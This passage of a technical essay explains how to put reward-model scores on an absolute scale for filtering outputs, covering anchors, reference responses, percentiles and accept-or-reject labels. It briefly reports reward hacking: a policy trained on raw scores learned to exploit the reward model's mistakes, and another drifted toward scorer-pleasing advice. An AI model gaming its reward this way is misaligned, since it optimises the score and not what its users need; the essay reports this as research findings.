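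The real error may be larger than 39 points, because this calculation treats the ratings within each pool as exact. Errors in individual ratings largely average out if the 100 comparisons involve many different items, but if a single item from A takes part in all of them, any error in its rating is added in full to the error in the offset. The developer could also fit one Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons, within and between pools, which takes these uncertainties into account. The ratings in pool A would then change slightly, and the cutoff would have to change with them.

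Errors also build up when pools are linked in a chain. If a developer links each month's pool to the previous month's with a standard error of 39 points, the standard error after four links is 78 points, assuming the links' errors are independent. *zELO* (Pipitone, Houir Alami and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rule of thumb within a pool, that the variance of a rating difference grows in proportion to the number of comparisons separating two items. It therefore gives every item several opponents and arranges the pairs so that short chains connect all the items. A developer with monthly pools can likewise keep the chain short by linking each new pool directly to the original one.

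Linking preserves the standard set by the old cutoff, so if a cutoff of 1200 let through too many bad outputs in pool A, the equivalent cutoff of 1373 will let through too many in pool B.

### When an offset is not enough

Adding a constant to one set of ratings aligns it with another only if a point means the same on both scales. Kargi and Salinas tested this on a leaderboard of 55 language models by comparing ratings from human votes with ratings from eight model judges, each of which judged roughly 25,000 pairs of answers. The judges ranked the models much as people did, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98, but their ratings differed from the human ones by 27 to 63 points on average. Every judge tended to rate weak models lower and strong models higher than people did, so its scale was stretched relative to the human one.

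The cause, according to Kargi and Salinas, is that the usual procedure reduces each judgement to a win, a loss or a tie. Scores of 9 and 8 therefore affect the ratings in the same way as scores of 8 and 2. When they estimated win probabilities from the score differences and fitted the Bradley-Terry model to those probabilities, the mean error fell to 17.9 points.

Converting a stretched scale requires a slope as well as an offset, and the developer can't estimate a slope from anchors that all have similar ratings. In the example above, it would be sensible to repeat the cross-pool comparisons at several rating levels. If items from A won 73% of comparisons at 1400 but only 55% at 1000, the offset would be 173 points at the upper level and 35 at the lower one, and their average would be wrong at both levels. If the slope is uncertain, it is safest to put anchors near the cutoff, where an error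 changes decisions.

In March 2024, FIDE, the international chess federation, changed both the level and the spread of its lower ratings to correct deflation at the bottom of the scale. It raised every standard rating below 2000 by 40% of its distance from 2000. A rating R became 0.6R + 800, so a player at 1200 moved to 1520 and a player at 1600 moved to 1760. An entry requirement of 1500 would now admit the first player, who had not improved. To keep the same standard, the requirement would have to rise to 1700. The gap between the two players also shrank from 400 points to 240, which reduced the predicted odds in the stronger player's favor from 10 to 1 to about 4 to 1.

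### How the anchor affects the errors

Bradley-Terry software must fix the free constant, usually by giving one item a score of 0 or by making all the scores sum to 0. Both methods give the same differences between items, but their standard errors can be very different. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, illustrate this with a survey in which 52 people made 750 comparisons among 21 online activities. The software gave a score of 0 to the first activity in the data, "Virtual Meeting", which had appeared in only 8 comparisons.

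When "Virtual Meeting" was fixed at 0, its score had no error and the confidence intervals for all the other activities were very wide. When the scores were made to sum to 0, its interval was wide and most of the others were narrow. The intervals change because an item's reported error is the error of its difference from the reference point. If the reference is a poorly measured item, its uncertainty is included in every difference. Wu and colleagues prove that the sum-to-zero rule gives the smallest total variance, and recommend it for that reason.

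A sum-to-zero scale has its zero at the average of the pool, so the zero moves whenever the pool changes. Carrying a cutoff from one pool to another therefore requires anchor items that stay the same in both. The anchors' ratings are uncertain, and no choice of constraint removes that uncertainty, but comparing the anchors more often reduces it. An item with 8 comparisons against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of at least 0.71 logits, or 123 Elo points. With 200 comparisons, the minimum falls to 25 Elo points. Using several anchors also helps, because one unusual item then has less influence.

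In comparative judgement, teachers or examiners choose the better of two school essays at a time, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into scores. Each score is relative to the other essays in the same year. To carry a grade boundary forward, an exam board can include some of last year's essays, called anchor scripts, in this year's comparisons. Suppose the boundary was 0.4 last year, and the anchor scripts averaged 0.9 then but average 0.5 this year. The anchor scripts haven't changed, so this year's essays must be stronger, and the boundary moves down by the same amount, to 0.0. Keeping it at 0.4 would fail some pupils whose essays would have passed last year.

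This works only if examiners judge old and new essays the same way. If last year's pupils wrote about a holiday and this year's wrote about a scientific discovery, an examiner may give this year's essays credit for a harder subject, or mark them down for being less lively. The estimated offset then includes the examiners' reaction to the topic as well as any difference in writing.

### Comparing outputs to different prompts

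Each prompt in reward-model data is a small pool of its own, and C(x) is its unknown offset. Linking 50,000 prompts one at a time, with 100 comparisons each, would take 5 million comparisons and still leave an error of about 39 points or more in each offset. A neural scorer can use fewer comparisons because it estimates the offsets from features that prompts share. It still needs some comparisons between outputs to different prompts, because C(x) cancels when both outputs answer the same prompt.

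Sun and colleagues argue that such cross-prompt comparisons are also better training data. Two answers to the same prompt are often similar in quality, and raters make more mistakes on close pairs. If the true scores of a prompt's answers follow a normal distribution with variance σ², and the log-odds of a correct choice are β times the true difference, raters choose correctly 67% of the time when β²σ² = 1 and 84% when β²σ² = 10. Answers to different prompts differ more on average, because the prompts' mean scores differ too. Sun and colleagues prove that cross-prompt comparisons produce at least as many correct labels, provided that the scores for each prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution and that β is the same for both kinds of comparison.

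The experiments used answers from six language models to prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with 40,000 comparisons in the main runs. Scorers trained on random cross-prompt pairs were better at choosing among 500 answers to a new prompt than scorers trained on same-prompt pairs. The advantage was largest when the two answers to each prompt were similar in quality. When the researchers paired each prompt's best answer with its worst, most of the advantage disappeared, although training on cross-prompt pairs did not appear to make the scorers worse.

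These results are limited evidence about filtering. Choosing the best of 500 answers to one prompt doesn't depend on C(x), so the test showed that ranking improved but not whether scores had become comparable across prompts. The labels also came from an existing reward model, with simulated errors that depended only on the difference between its two scores. If that reward model had been trained on same-prompt pairs, its offsets were partly arbitrary, and the new scorer would have learned them as if they reflected quality.

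The simulation also assumed that it is no harder to compare answers to different prompts than answers to the same one. A person who has to choose between a good recipe for pancakes and a proof with one gap may not have a clear idea of what "better" means. Some raters will ask which answer serves its user better, and others will be impressed by the proof. Suppose a rater adds a bonus D(x) for the difficulty of the prompt. The log-odds of preferring y₁ to y₂ are then

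q(x₁,y₁) − q(x₂,y₂) + D(x₁) − D(x₂),

where q is quality. The comparisons determine only the sum q + D, and more of them will estimate that sum more precisely without separating its parts. A filter that uses the result will be lenient on hard prompts and strict on easy ones. Clear instructions should help, such as asking raters which answer comes closer to meeting its own user's need, but how well they would work is an empirical question.

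### Linking prompts through shared questions

Normalising scores within each prompt avoids cross-prompt comparisons but, like subtracting an average, doesn't put scores from different prompts on a common scale. Pipitone and colleagues trained a reranker, a model that scores how relevant a document is to a search query, on 112,000 queries with 100 documents each. They fitted ratings separately for each query and made each query's ratings sum to zero. That step alone would give the best of 100 irrelevant documents a positive rating. ZeroEntropy's *Paper TLDR* (2025), a summary by the company that developed the method, lists cross-query calibration as another component.

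A method that links queries without asking anyone to compare across them comes from Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*. A language model first compares the documents for each query with one another, which gives Bradley-Terry scores θ. It then answers the same five yes-or-no questions about every document, from whether the document is on topic to whether it treats the topic in depth. These questions play the part of shared items. For query j, the probability that a document passes question c is

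1 / (1 + e^−γ_c(s_jθ + a_j − d_c)),

where d_c is the difficulty of the question and γ_c measures how sharply it separates better documents from worse ones. Both are the same for all queries. The offset a_j and the scale s_j belong to the query, and the answers about its documents determine them. If the documents for one query pass far fewer questions than documents with the same Bradley-Terry scores do elsewhere, the fit gives that query a lower offset. The order of its documents stays as it was, because s_j is always positive.

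In one collection of datasets, the scale s_j ranged from 0.86 at the 5th percentile of queries to 2.72 at the 95th, so a gap of one logit on one query could represent three times as much relevance as the same gap on another. Correcting only the offsets would have left these differences in scale.

To check the linked scores, Schmidt and colleagues had 46 people grade documents without seeing the scores. The correlation between a query's mean score and its mean human grade was 0.538 before linking and 0.795 after. The first correlation was probably above zero because people graded only documents that rerankers had placed near the top, and such documents score further above the rest of their pool when they are relevant. The difficulty of the questions also carried over fairly well to datasets left out of the fit. The study concerned search results, and a filter for chatbot answers would need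 its own questions, but the method doesn't depend on the subject.

The zero point of the linked scale is still a convention, and Schmidt and colleagues set it at the average difficulty of the five questions. On this scale, a document at −2.57 has a 50% chance of being judged on topic, and one at 0.71 has a 50% chance of being judged a direct answer. A developer can use either value as the cutoff for every query, but has to decide whether an acceptable document must answer the query or only be about it.

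## Using a reference response as the zero

The unknown amount C(x) is the same for every output to a prompt, so subtracting one output's score from another's removes it. Let y_ref be a fixed reference response to prompt x. The centred score of an output y is

d(x,y) = r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref).

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that a rater prefers y to the reference is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the centred score, so a centred score of 0 means an even chance. A developer who wants at least a 90% chance must require a centred score of at least log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The cutoff is about 1.1 for 75% and 4.6 for 99%. For the 90% target, the cutoff on the raw score is r(x,y_ref) + 2.2, which differs from prompt to prompt.

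In the earlier example of prompts A and B, suppose each prompt has a reference whose quality is midway between its acceptable and unacceptable outputs. Scorer 1 gives the two references 2 and −2, and scorer 3 gives them −8 and −2. Subtracting the reference's score from each output's score gives 1 for the acceptable outputs and −1 for the unacceptable ones under both scorers, so a cutoff of 0 separates them on both prompts.

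The cutoff works here because both references are at the boundary of what is acceptable. In general, the centred score estimates β(q(x,y) − q(x,y_ref)), where q is quality and β is how consistently raters notice differences in it. Subtraction replaces an arbitrary zero with the quality of the reference. If the reference is excellent on one prompt and poor on another, the filter will be strict on the first and lenient on the second. Subtraction also doesn't remove β, so a cutoff of 2.2 is still stricter on prompts where raters are less consistent.

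### The log-sigmoid-centred transformation

Wang and colleagues used a reference to define what "good" means when a reward model trains a language model. Let G = 1 if output y is good for prompt x, and let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the language model produces y before training. The goal is a model that produces what the old one would if somebody threw away every output that wasn't good. By Bayes' rule, its probabilities are

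p(y | x, G=1) ∝ π₀(y|x) · p(G=1 | x,y).

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average of some utility u(x,y), minus a penalty of weight γ for moving away from π₀. The best solution has the known form

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(u(x,y)/γ).

When γ = 1, the two expressions match if u is the logarithm of p(G=1 | x,y). Other values of γ make the selection stricter or looser. Wang and colleagues then define a good output as one that a rater would prefer to the reference. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of that, so

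u(x,y) = log( 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref))) ).

This is the log-sigmoid-centred transformation. Well below the reference, u rises by about 1 for each point of score, and well above it u hardly rises. Suppose one output has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. With γ = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second output relative to the first by about 10, while training on u multiplies them by 1.01. The smaller change seems more sensible, since the scorer probably can't distinguish two such outputs.

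For a filter on a single property, only the subtraction matters. The log-sigmoid always increases with the centred score, so requiring u > log 0.9 accepts the same outputs as requiring d > 2.2. Training, however, needs both steps. When Wang and colleagues subtracted the reference without applying the log-sigmoid, the results didn't change, because C(x) doesn't affect training. When they applied the log-sigmoid to raw scores, which is equivalent to using a reference score of 0 for every prompt, the results got worse.

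The logarithm is useful when an output has to be good in several ways at once. If raters' judgements of each property are independent for a given output, the sum of the transformed scores is the log-probability that the output is good on all of them. For example, suppose one output has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their centred scores both add up to about 4.4, so a cutoff on that sum can't distinguish them. Their probabilities of being good on both properties are 81% and 45%, so a cutoff between those values blocks only the second output.

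### What the experiments tested

For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. Because a canned reply like this is useless as a standard for helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile of the scores of the model's own outputs before training for that, estimated from 64 sampled outputs per prompt.

They trained small reward models on public datasets of about 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, then trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 against them with various penalties for moving away from the original model. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons and with a larger PaLM 2 that compared outputs directly. In both evaluations, training on transformed scores did better than training on raw ones at every distance from the original model. Transformed scores also did better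 when the goal was to be both helpful and harmless, whether they were used for training or for picking the best of up to 191 outputs.

Choosing among finished outputs is the closest of these tests to filtering, but it always returns an output, even if all of them are unacceptable. Wang and colleagues didn't set a cutoff on the transformed score or measure how many unacceptable outputs such a cutoff would let through.

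A later comparison was less favourable to the transformation as a training method. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model in several ways against the same reward model, then had DeepSeek-V3 compare each result with the starting model, adjusting for answer length. The model trained on raw scores won 0.1% of the time, because it had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The log-sigmoid-centred version won 47.6%. The best version won 70.8%, using the probability of beating a reference as the reward without taking its logarithm. That gap doesn't matter for filtering, because with the same reference the probability and its logarithm rank outputs identically.

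Fu and colleagues compared the scorer's predicted chance of an output beating a reference with how often DeepSeek-V3 preferred the output. The two rose together until the predicted chance reached about 0.8, and above that the relationship weakened. A 90% requirement falls in this unreliable range. The outputs came from models being trained to raise the score, so the predictions may be more accurate for outputs from models not trained this way. A developer should still check with real comparisons that outputs with a centred score of 2.2 beat the reference about nine times in ten.

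### Four kinds of reference

The reference decides what the zero means and how much work the filter has to do for each new prompt.

| Reference | Meaning of a centred score of 0 | Extra work per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Canned refusal | As good as refusing | Score 1 text |
| Human-written answer | As good as that person's answer | Write and score 1 answer |
| Output of a fixed older model | As good as that model's answer | Generate and score 1 output |
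| 85th percentile of 64 own outputs | Better than 85% of the model's outputs | Generate and score 64 outputs |

A canned refusal is the easiest reference to produce, and its quality is fairly predictable when the only question is whether an output does harm. But if a user asks for help with a crime, refusing may be the best possible response, and a second refusal in different words has only about a 50% chance of beating the first. A cutoff of 2.2 would block the second refusal. A cutoff somewhat below 0 makes more sense here. At −1, the filter accepts outputs that have at least a 27% chance of beating the reference refusal.

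But an output can score higher than a refusal without being safe. Raters might prefer a sympathetic answer that gives away part of a dangerous procedure to a curt "I can't answer that", and a scorer trained on their choices will then score that answer higher. In the harmlessness runs that used raw scores, Wang and colleagues found that the model increasingly told users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer, because the scorer rewarded such advice. Adding this advice to a harmful answer could well raise its score above that of the refusal.

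The wording of the refusal also affects the zero. A developer can measure this effect by scoring several refusals on the same prompts. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) used a similar design, in which five reward models scored five response strategies for each query.

**Human-written answers.** A person who knows the subject can write an answer that is only just good enough, which puts the zero where the developer wants it. Existing human answers are less suitable because their writers were usually trying to write good answers, so a cutoff of 0 would block many acceptable outputs. The bigger problem is that most filters receive prompts nobody has seen before. Human references are practical for something like a bank's list of 200 common questions, but not for a general chatbot.

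An older, fixed model can supply a reference response for any prompt, and a developer who is replacing it may want to know whether the new answer is at least as good. The older model has to be close to the required standard. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models as the common opponent in a benchmark of 750 prompts. The strongest, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those comparisons didn't help to rank the others. The ranking with o3 as the opponent had a Kendall's tau of 0.82 with the ranking from all pairs, compared with 0.96 for a mid-ranked opponent. The weakest models also made poor opponents.

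That study ranked models using only wins, losses and ties, even though the judge had marked each win as clear or slight. A reward model gives a numerical difference, so it loses less information when the reference scores far above or below the outputs. Still, an extreme reference would put the cutoff at a large positive or negative centred score, where the predicted chances are least reliable.

An older model's answers also vary in quality from prompt to prompt. If it gets a hard tax question wrong, a new answer that is wrong in a less obvious way may have a 90% chance of beating the old one. Its answers to a single prompt vary too. If their scores have a standard deviation of 1 logit, a cutoff based on one answer has a random error of that size, and averaging the scores of ten answers reduces it to about 0.3. Fu and colleagues found that one reference per prompt worked as well as ten, but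 that was in training, where the errors average out over thousands of prompts, while a filter has to make each decision separately.

### Percentiles among the model's own outputs

A percentile shows how an output compares with everything else the model might have written. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces each score with the share of the base model's outputs to the same prompt that score lower, counting ties as half. The base model is the language model before training. A result of 0.85 means the output scores higher than 85% of the base model's outputs.

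Using percentiles removes more than C(x), because any change to a prompt's scores that preserves their order leaves the percentiles unchanged. Multiplying the scores by ten, for example, would make a centred score ten times larger but would not affect the percentiles. To show that real scores need such a correction, Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 outputs for each of ten prompts and found that the relation between score and rank differed between prompts.

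The drawback for a filter is that the base model's percentiles are, by definition, spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so a cutoff of 0.85 accepts 15% of its outputs regardless of their quality. If all the outputs to one prompt are acceptable and all the outputs to another are unacceptable, the filter accepts 15% of each, and half of the accepted outputs are bad, the same as without a filter. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found a milder version of this problem when they subtracted each prompt's average score, which made the selected answers worse for all six reward models.

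Redrawing until an output passes makes the problem worse. In one test, Balashankar and colleagues generated outputs until one exceeded the base model's 85th percentile, with a limit of 32 attempts. An unchanged base model needs about seven attempts on average, and the chance that all 32 fail is 0.85³², or about 0.6%. Such a filter will therefore return an answer to nearly every prompt, even if the model can't answer it. The test measured how often the results beat the base model's outputs, not whether they were good enough.

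In training, the even spread is an advantage. The formula for the best trained model contains a normalising constant for each prompt, which is very hard to estimate from raw scores. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculated that estimating it could take around 10⁴⁰ samples if the scores follow a normal distribution. With percentiles, the constant is the same for all prompts and has an exact formula. Their method can therefore learn from single scored outputs instead of pairs, and it outperformed several methods based on pairs or score differences in chat and programming tests. These results support training on percentiles, but they don't make a percentile an absolute standard.

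A percentile estimated from samples is also imprecise. With 64 outputs, the standard error at the 85th percentile is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 64) ≈ 0.045,

or about 4.5 percentage points, so an output that appears to be at the 85th percentile could easily be at the 76th or the 94th. Reducing the error to 1 point takes about 1,275 outputs. Balashankar and colleagues also give a bound that covers every possible output to a prompt at once. For 100 samples and 95% confidence it is 13.6 points.

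They used 100 samples per prompt, and the calibration took about 29% of total training time. They could reuse those samples throughout training, but a filter has to draw new ones for each new prompt. Wang and colleagues avoided this by training two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of a prompt's scores from the prompt alone. The 85th percentile of a normal distribution is about 1.04 standard deviations above its mean, so a filter could estimate the reference from those predictions without generating extra outputs.

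The estimate can be far off if the scores aren't normally distributed. Suppose nine in ten outputs score close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the rest are garbled and score −10. The mean is −1 and the overall standard deviation is about 3, so the predicted 85th percentile is about 2.1, which almost no output will reach.

A filter can also combine a percentile with a centred score. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) rejects a fixed reward threshold because median rewards varied greatly across 100 prompts. It takes a chosen percentile of the prompt's scores as the reference and calculates the Bradley-Terry probability that an output beats it. Unlike a plain percentile cutoff, a filter that required a 90% chance of beating the 85th percentile would accept a different share of outputs depending on how spread out their scores are. If the scores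 are normally distributed, it would accept about 0.06% of outputs when the standard deviation is 1 and about 4% when it is 3. But the spread doesn't measure quality. If a prompt has one short correct answer and the model always gives it, every output gets the same score and the filter blocks them all.

### When the scorer misjudges the reference

All these methods depend on the scorer rating the reference correctly. If it rates the reference 1.5 points too low, every output to that prompt gets a centred score that is 1.5 points too high. An output at the cutoff of 2.2 is then only 0.7 above the reference and has a 67% chance of beating it. The error acts as a new prompt offset, and comparing more outputs with the same reference score won't reveal it.

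Subtraction is still usually worthwhile, because score differences within pairs varied much less than the scores themselves across Banerjee and colleagues' ten reward models. But each of those pairs consisted of two ordinary answers. A one-line refusal or a human expert's answer may be unlike the outputs the scorer was trained on, so there is less reason to expect the errors to cancel. A developer can check by asking raters to compare a few hundred outputs with their references. If outputs with a centred score of 0 win 67% of the time instead of 50%, the scorer is overrating the references by about 0.7 points on average.

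People can also choose one reference reply for a whole class of prompts. C(x) cancels only if the reference and the output are scored with the same prompt, so the score of a good answer to one medical question can't serve as the zero for another. The reply therefore has to suit every prompt in the class, and the filter has to score it again with each one. For questions about doses of medicine, a pharmacist might write a short reply that tells the user to follow the leaflet and call a pharmacy if anything is unclear. The filter would accept only answers that beat this reply's score by a set margin. This takes one extra scoring per prompt, and a person decides what the zero means.

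No fixed reply would suit requests for poems or computer programs. For these, people could inspect outputs for a sample of prompts and choose a percentile cutoff for each class of request, perhaps the 20th for easy programming tasks and the 95th for hard ones. The filter would then be stricter where the model is weaker, but it would still accept 5% of the outputs for a hard task that the model always gets wrong. Also requiring the output to beat a plain "I can't do this" would help only if the scorer ranks an honest refusal above a program that looks right but doesn't work. Raters can provide the information needed for that ranking if they have an outside option, meaning they can reject every output they see.

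## Learning the zero from accept-or-reject judgements

Raters who accept or reject an output compare it with a standard instead of with another output, so their judgements provide the information that pairwise comparisons lack. Training can add a penalty of −log σ(r) for each output marked acceptable and −log σ(−r) for each one marked unacceptable, where r is the output's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). These penalties push the score towards the log-odds that a rater accepts the output, so a score of 0 means an even chance of acceptance.

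In the earlier example of prompts A and B, all three scorers had the same comparison loss, but their average label penalties per output are 0.68, 0.31 and 2.09. Scorer 2, the only one that works with a single cutoff, now has the lowest loss. Unlike the comparison loss, the label penalties depend on C(x).

Because a neural scorer uses the same parameters for every prompt, labels on some prompts also correct the scores on similar ones. A developer therefore needs to label only a fraction of the data, although the zero may be wrong for kinds of prompt that nobody labelled.

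### GopherCite's labels and its global cutoff

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind language model that answers a question and backs its answer with a word-for-word quote from a web page. Raters saw a question and two answers, and marked whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable reply) and supported (the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true). They then picked the answer they preferred or called a tie.

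A reward model learned from 33,242 of these pairs. Its loss was the average of the comparison loss and a loss for predicting whether an answer was both supported and plausible. GopherCite sampled up to 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. If that score fell below a cutoff shared by all questions, the system replied "I don't know".

When the best systems answered every question, raters judged 80% of the answers to short factual questions and 67% of the explanations supported and plausible. When the cutoff let the systems attempt 70% of the questions, these shares rose to over 90% for the factual questions and over 80% for the explanations. If the shares were exactly 90% and 80%, then out of 100 factual questions, a system would give 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, and withhold 17 good answers and 13 bad ones. Its false acceptance rate would be 35% and its false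 rejection rate 21%. For the explanations, the rates would be 42% and 16%.

The tests used only 115 and 121 questions, so the 90% confidence intervals extend about 6 points either side of the improved figure for factual questions and about 7 points for explanations. The figures also come from curves that show the results of different cutoffs on the test questions themselves, so a cutoff chosen in advance might do slightly worse.

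A global cutoff was practical here partly because the task was uniform. Every output was a claim with a quote, and raters asked the same two questions about each one. The reward model took both the claim and the quote as input, so it could often score the support without independent knowledge of the answer. Well-supported answers to easy and hard questions look alike in this respect, unlike a good poem and a good proof. Menick and colleagues drew a separate curve for each question set, so their results don't show that the same cutoff would suit both sets.

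The network's design determines how directly the labels helped. If both losses trained the same score, the labels fixed its level. If the label prediction had its own output, C(x) remained free in the preference score, and the labels could affect it only through shared layers. Menick and colleagues call the label prediction an auxiliary loss, which could describe either design. A developer who copies the method should apply the label loss to the same score that the cutoff will filter on.

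The meaning of the cutoff depends on what the raters were asked. GopherCite's answers were no more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers, because a quote can support a claim that isn't true, for instance when the quoted document is about a fictional world.

### An imaginary response on the boundary

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained a single score on both labels and comparisons. Its "cost model" measures harm, so a higher cost c is worse. This reverses the convention used here, so r = −c, and a filter would accept responses with c < 0. Raters labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared two responses to the same prompt, judging harmlessness and helpfulness separately.

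Suppose the raters judged y_w more harmful than y_l. The loss for the pair is

−log σ(c(x,y_w) − c(x,y_l)) − log σ(s_w · c(x,y_w)) − log σ(s_l · c(x,y_l)),

where s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. If the harmful response has a cost of 2 and the harmless one a cost of −1, the loss is 0.05 + 0.13 + 0.31 = 0.49. Adding 5 to both costs leaves the comparison term at 0.05 but raises the total to 4.07, because the harmless response now has a cost of 4.

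Dai and colleagues explain that the label terms are Bradley-Terry comparisons too. They suppose that each prompt has a response y₀ exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of 0. The probability that a rater finds y more harmful than y₀ is then σ(c(x,y) − 0), which is the probability in the label term. Labelling a response harmful or harmless is therefore equivalent to judging it more or less harmful than y₀.

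The imaginary response serves as a reference response, but nobody has to write it and the scorer can't assign it the wrong cost. It also makes costs comparable across prompts, because its cost is 0 on all of them. The method assumes that a single scale fits both kinds of judgement. A response with a cost of 2 must have both an 88% chance of being labelled harmful and a 98% chance of being judged more harmful than a response with a cost of −2. If raters are much more consistent when they compare than when they label, no set of costs will fit both.

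On test data, the cost model separated the responses into a safe and an unsafe cluster. Dai and colleagues then used it to train a language model. They wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0, but this is hard to enforce in training, so they limited the average cost instead. Some responses can have costs above 0 even if the average is below 0. A filter can check each response and reject those with costs above 0.

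### Can comparisons outweigh the labels?

When two responses are both safe, the comparison term still pushes up the cost of the more harmful one. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that enough comparisons will push it above 0 despite its label. In their example, y₁ is very safe and has a fixed cost of −0.9. The response y₂ also has a "safe" label, but raters always judge it more harmful than y₁. With N comparisons and K labels, the part of the loss that depends on the cost of y₂ is

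−N log σ(c₂ + 0.9) − K log σ(−c₂).

The loss is lowest where the upward push from the comparisons equals the downward push from the labels:

N / (1 + e^(c₂ + 0.9)) = K σ(c₂).

For N = 2K, Pandit and colleagues estimate the solution as about 0.1, and a more exact calculation gives 0.12. The cost model would therefore classify a safe response as unsafe. They add that K responses form K(K−1)/2 pairs, so five responses are enough for two comparisons per label.

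The calculation is correct, but its weights differ from those in Dai and colleagues' loss. Their loss includes a label term for each of the two responses in every comparison, so it counts a response's label ten times if the response appears in ten comparisons. With these weights, N and K are equal, and y₂ settles at −0.45, halfway between y₁ and the boundary.

The result also depends on holding the cost of y₁ at −0.9. The label on y₁ and the comparisons both push that cost down, and as it falls, the cost of y₂ can fall too. The table shows where the cost of y₂ settles for two fixed costs of y₁.

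| Comparisons per label | y₁ at −0.9 | y₁ at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.45 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.52 |
| 10 | 1.52 | 0.65 |

The objection therefore matters most to a developer who adds a few labels to a large set of comparisons and weights every judgement equally. The simplest remedy is to give the labels more weight. If the labels on y₂ have at least as much total weight as its comparisons, the cost of y₂ in this example stays below 0 whenever the cost of y₁ does.

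In another example, Pandit and colleagues report a loss of 12.2 for a model that scores both responses correctly. The loss should be about 0.44, but they put the safe response in the position that Dai and colleagues use for the more harmful one.

Their experiments are stronger evidence against the cost model. They trained a classifier on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, without any comparisons, and ran it and the cost model on 1,000 responses from the language model that Dai and colleagues had trained. The cost model accepted 94 responses, and human experts confirmed 86 of them as safe. The classifier accepted 786, and the experts confirmed 714. About 91% of the responses each accepted were therefore safe, but the cost model blocked at least 88% of the safe responses, since there were at least 714 of them.

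A misplaced zero would explain this, but so would a cost model that is too sensitive to alarming words, a problem Pandit and colleagues also report. For example, the model gave an unsafe score of 0.80 to a reply that advised someone without a lockpick to call a locksmith. The counts don't show how many safe responses a higher cost cutoff would have let through. The prompts also came from the same team's test set, but the gap was just as large on XSTest, an independent set of 450 prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words.

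### Letting raters reject every output

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, obtain a zero from a single choice. The rater sees J outputs to a prompt and either picks one or rejects them all, which is the outside option. Their model is adapted from economists' models of choice. If the outputs have scores r₁ to r_J, then

P(choose output i) = e^(r_i) / (1 + e^(r₁) + … + e^(r_J))

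P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₁) + … + e^(r_J)).

The outside option has a score of 0, so it contributes e⁰ = 1 to the denominator. An output's score is therefore the log-odds of choosing it over rejecting everything. Adding the same nonzero amount to every output's score changes the predictions, whereas that amount would cancel in Bradley-Terry, which is the formula for two outputs without the outside option.

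| Scores | Choose the first | Choose the second | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 1 and −1 | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% |
| −1 and −3 | 25.9% | 3.5% | 70.5% |

The first output is 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as the second in every row, so ordinary comparisons couldn't distinguish the rows, but the share of rejections can. Rho and Lee treat an output as acceptable if its score is above 0, though they use a higher cutoff for reliability when the system draws many outputs.

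The formula assumes that raters perceive each option's value with an independent random error drawn from the same Gumbel distribution, and that they pick whichever option seems best. The value of rejecting everything can differ between prompts. For example, a rater may tolerate a small mistake in a story but not in a factual answer. Scores are measured relative to this value, so a cutoff of 0 means "good enough for this request" on every prompt. If some raters are strict and others lenient, the learned standard will be somewhere between theirs.

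Independent errors are a poor assumption when outputs resemble each other. If a rater sees one output with a score of −1, the model predicts a 73% chance of rejection. If the rater sees two nearly identical outputs with that score, the prediction falls to 58%, though few people would be more willing to accept a bad answer because they saw it twice. If raters still reject 73% of the time, training gives both outputs a score of about −1.7 instead of −1. Rho and Lee accept the assumption as an approximation and note that similar alternatives need a richer model. A developer can reduce the problem by removing near-duplicates before raters see them.

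A single choice also provides less information than a label on every output, because a rater who picks y₁ doesn't indicate whether y₂ was acceptable. To test their scorer, Rho and Lee count each chosen output as acceptable and every output in a rejected set as unacceptable, and leave out the rest. If raters reject 10 of 100 pairs, the test set contains 90 acceptable outputs and 20 unacceptable ones, and omits the other 90. The omitted outputs probably include many borderline ones, so error rates on this test may be lower than on all outputs.

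The experiments used simulated choices instead of human raters. The researchers used a sentiment model to score pairs of film-review continuations from −1 to 1 and gave the outside option a score of 0. They then added random errors of the kind the choice model assumes and recorded the option with the highest result as the choice. Because the data were built to fit the choice model's assumptions, the experiments don't show how well it describes real raters.

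### What happens when rejections are added or removed

If only 10% of choices are rejections, a developer may be tempted to duplicate them until they make up half the data. Rho and Lee warn against this, because it moves the zero. Let Q be the true share of a kind of choice and H its share after rebalancing. The learned score becomes

r′ = r + log(H_accept/Q_accept) − log(H_reject/Q_reject).

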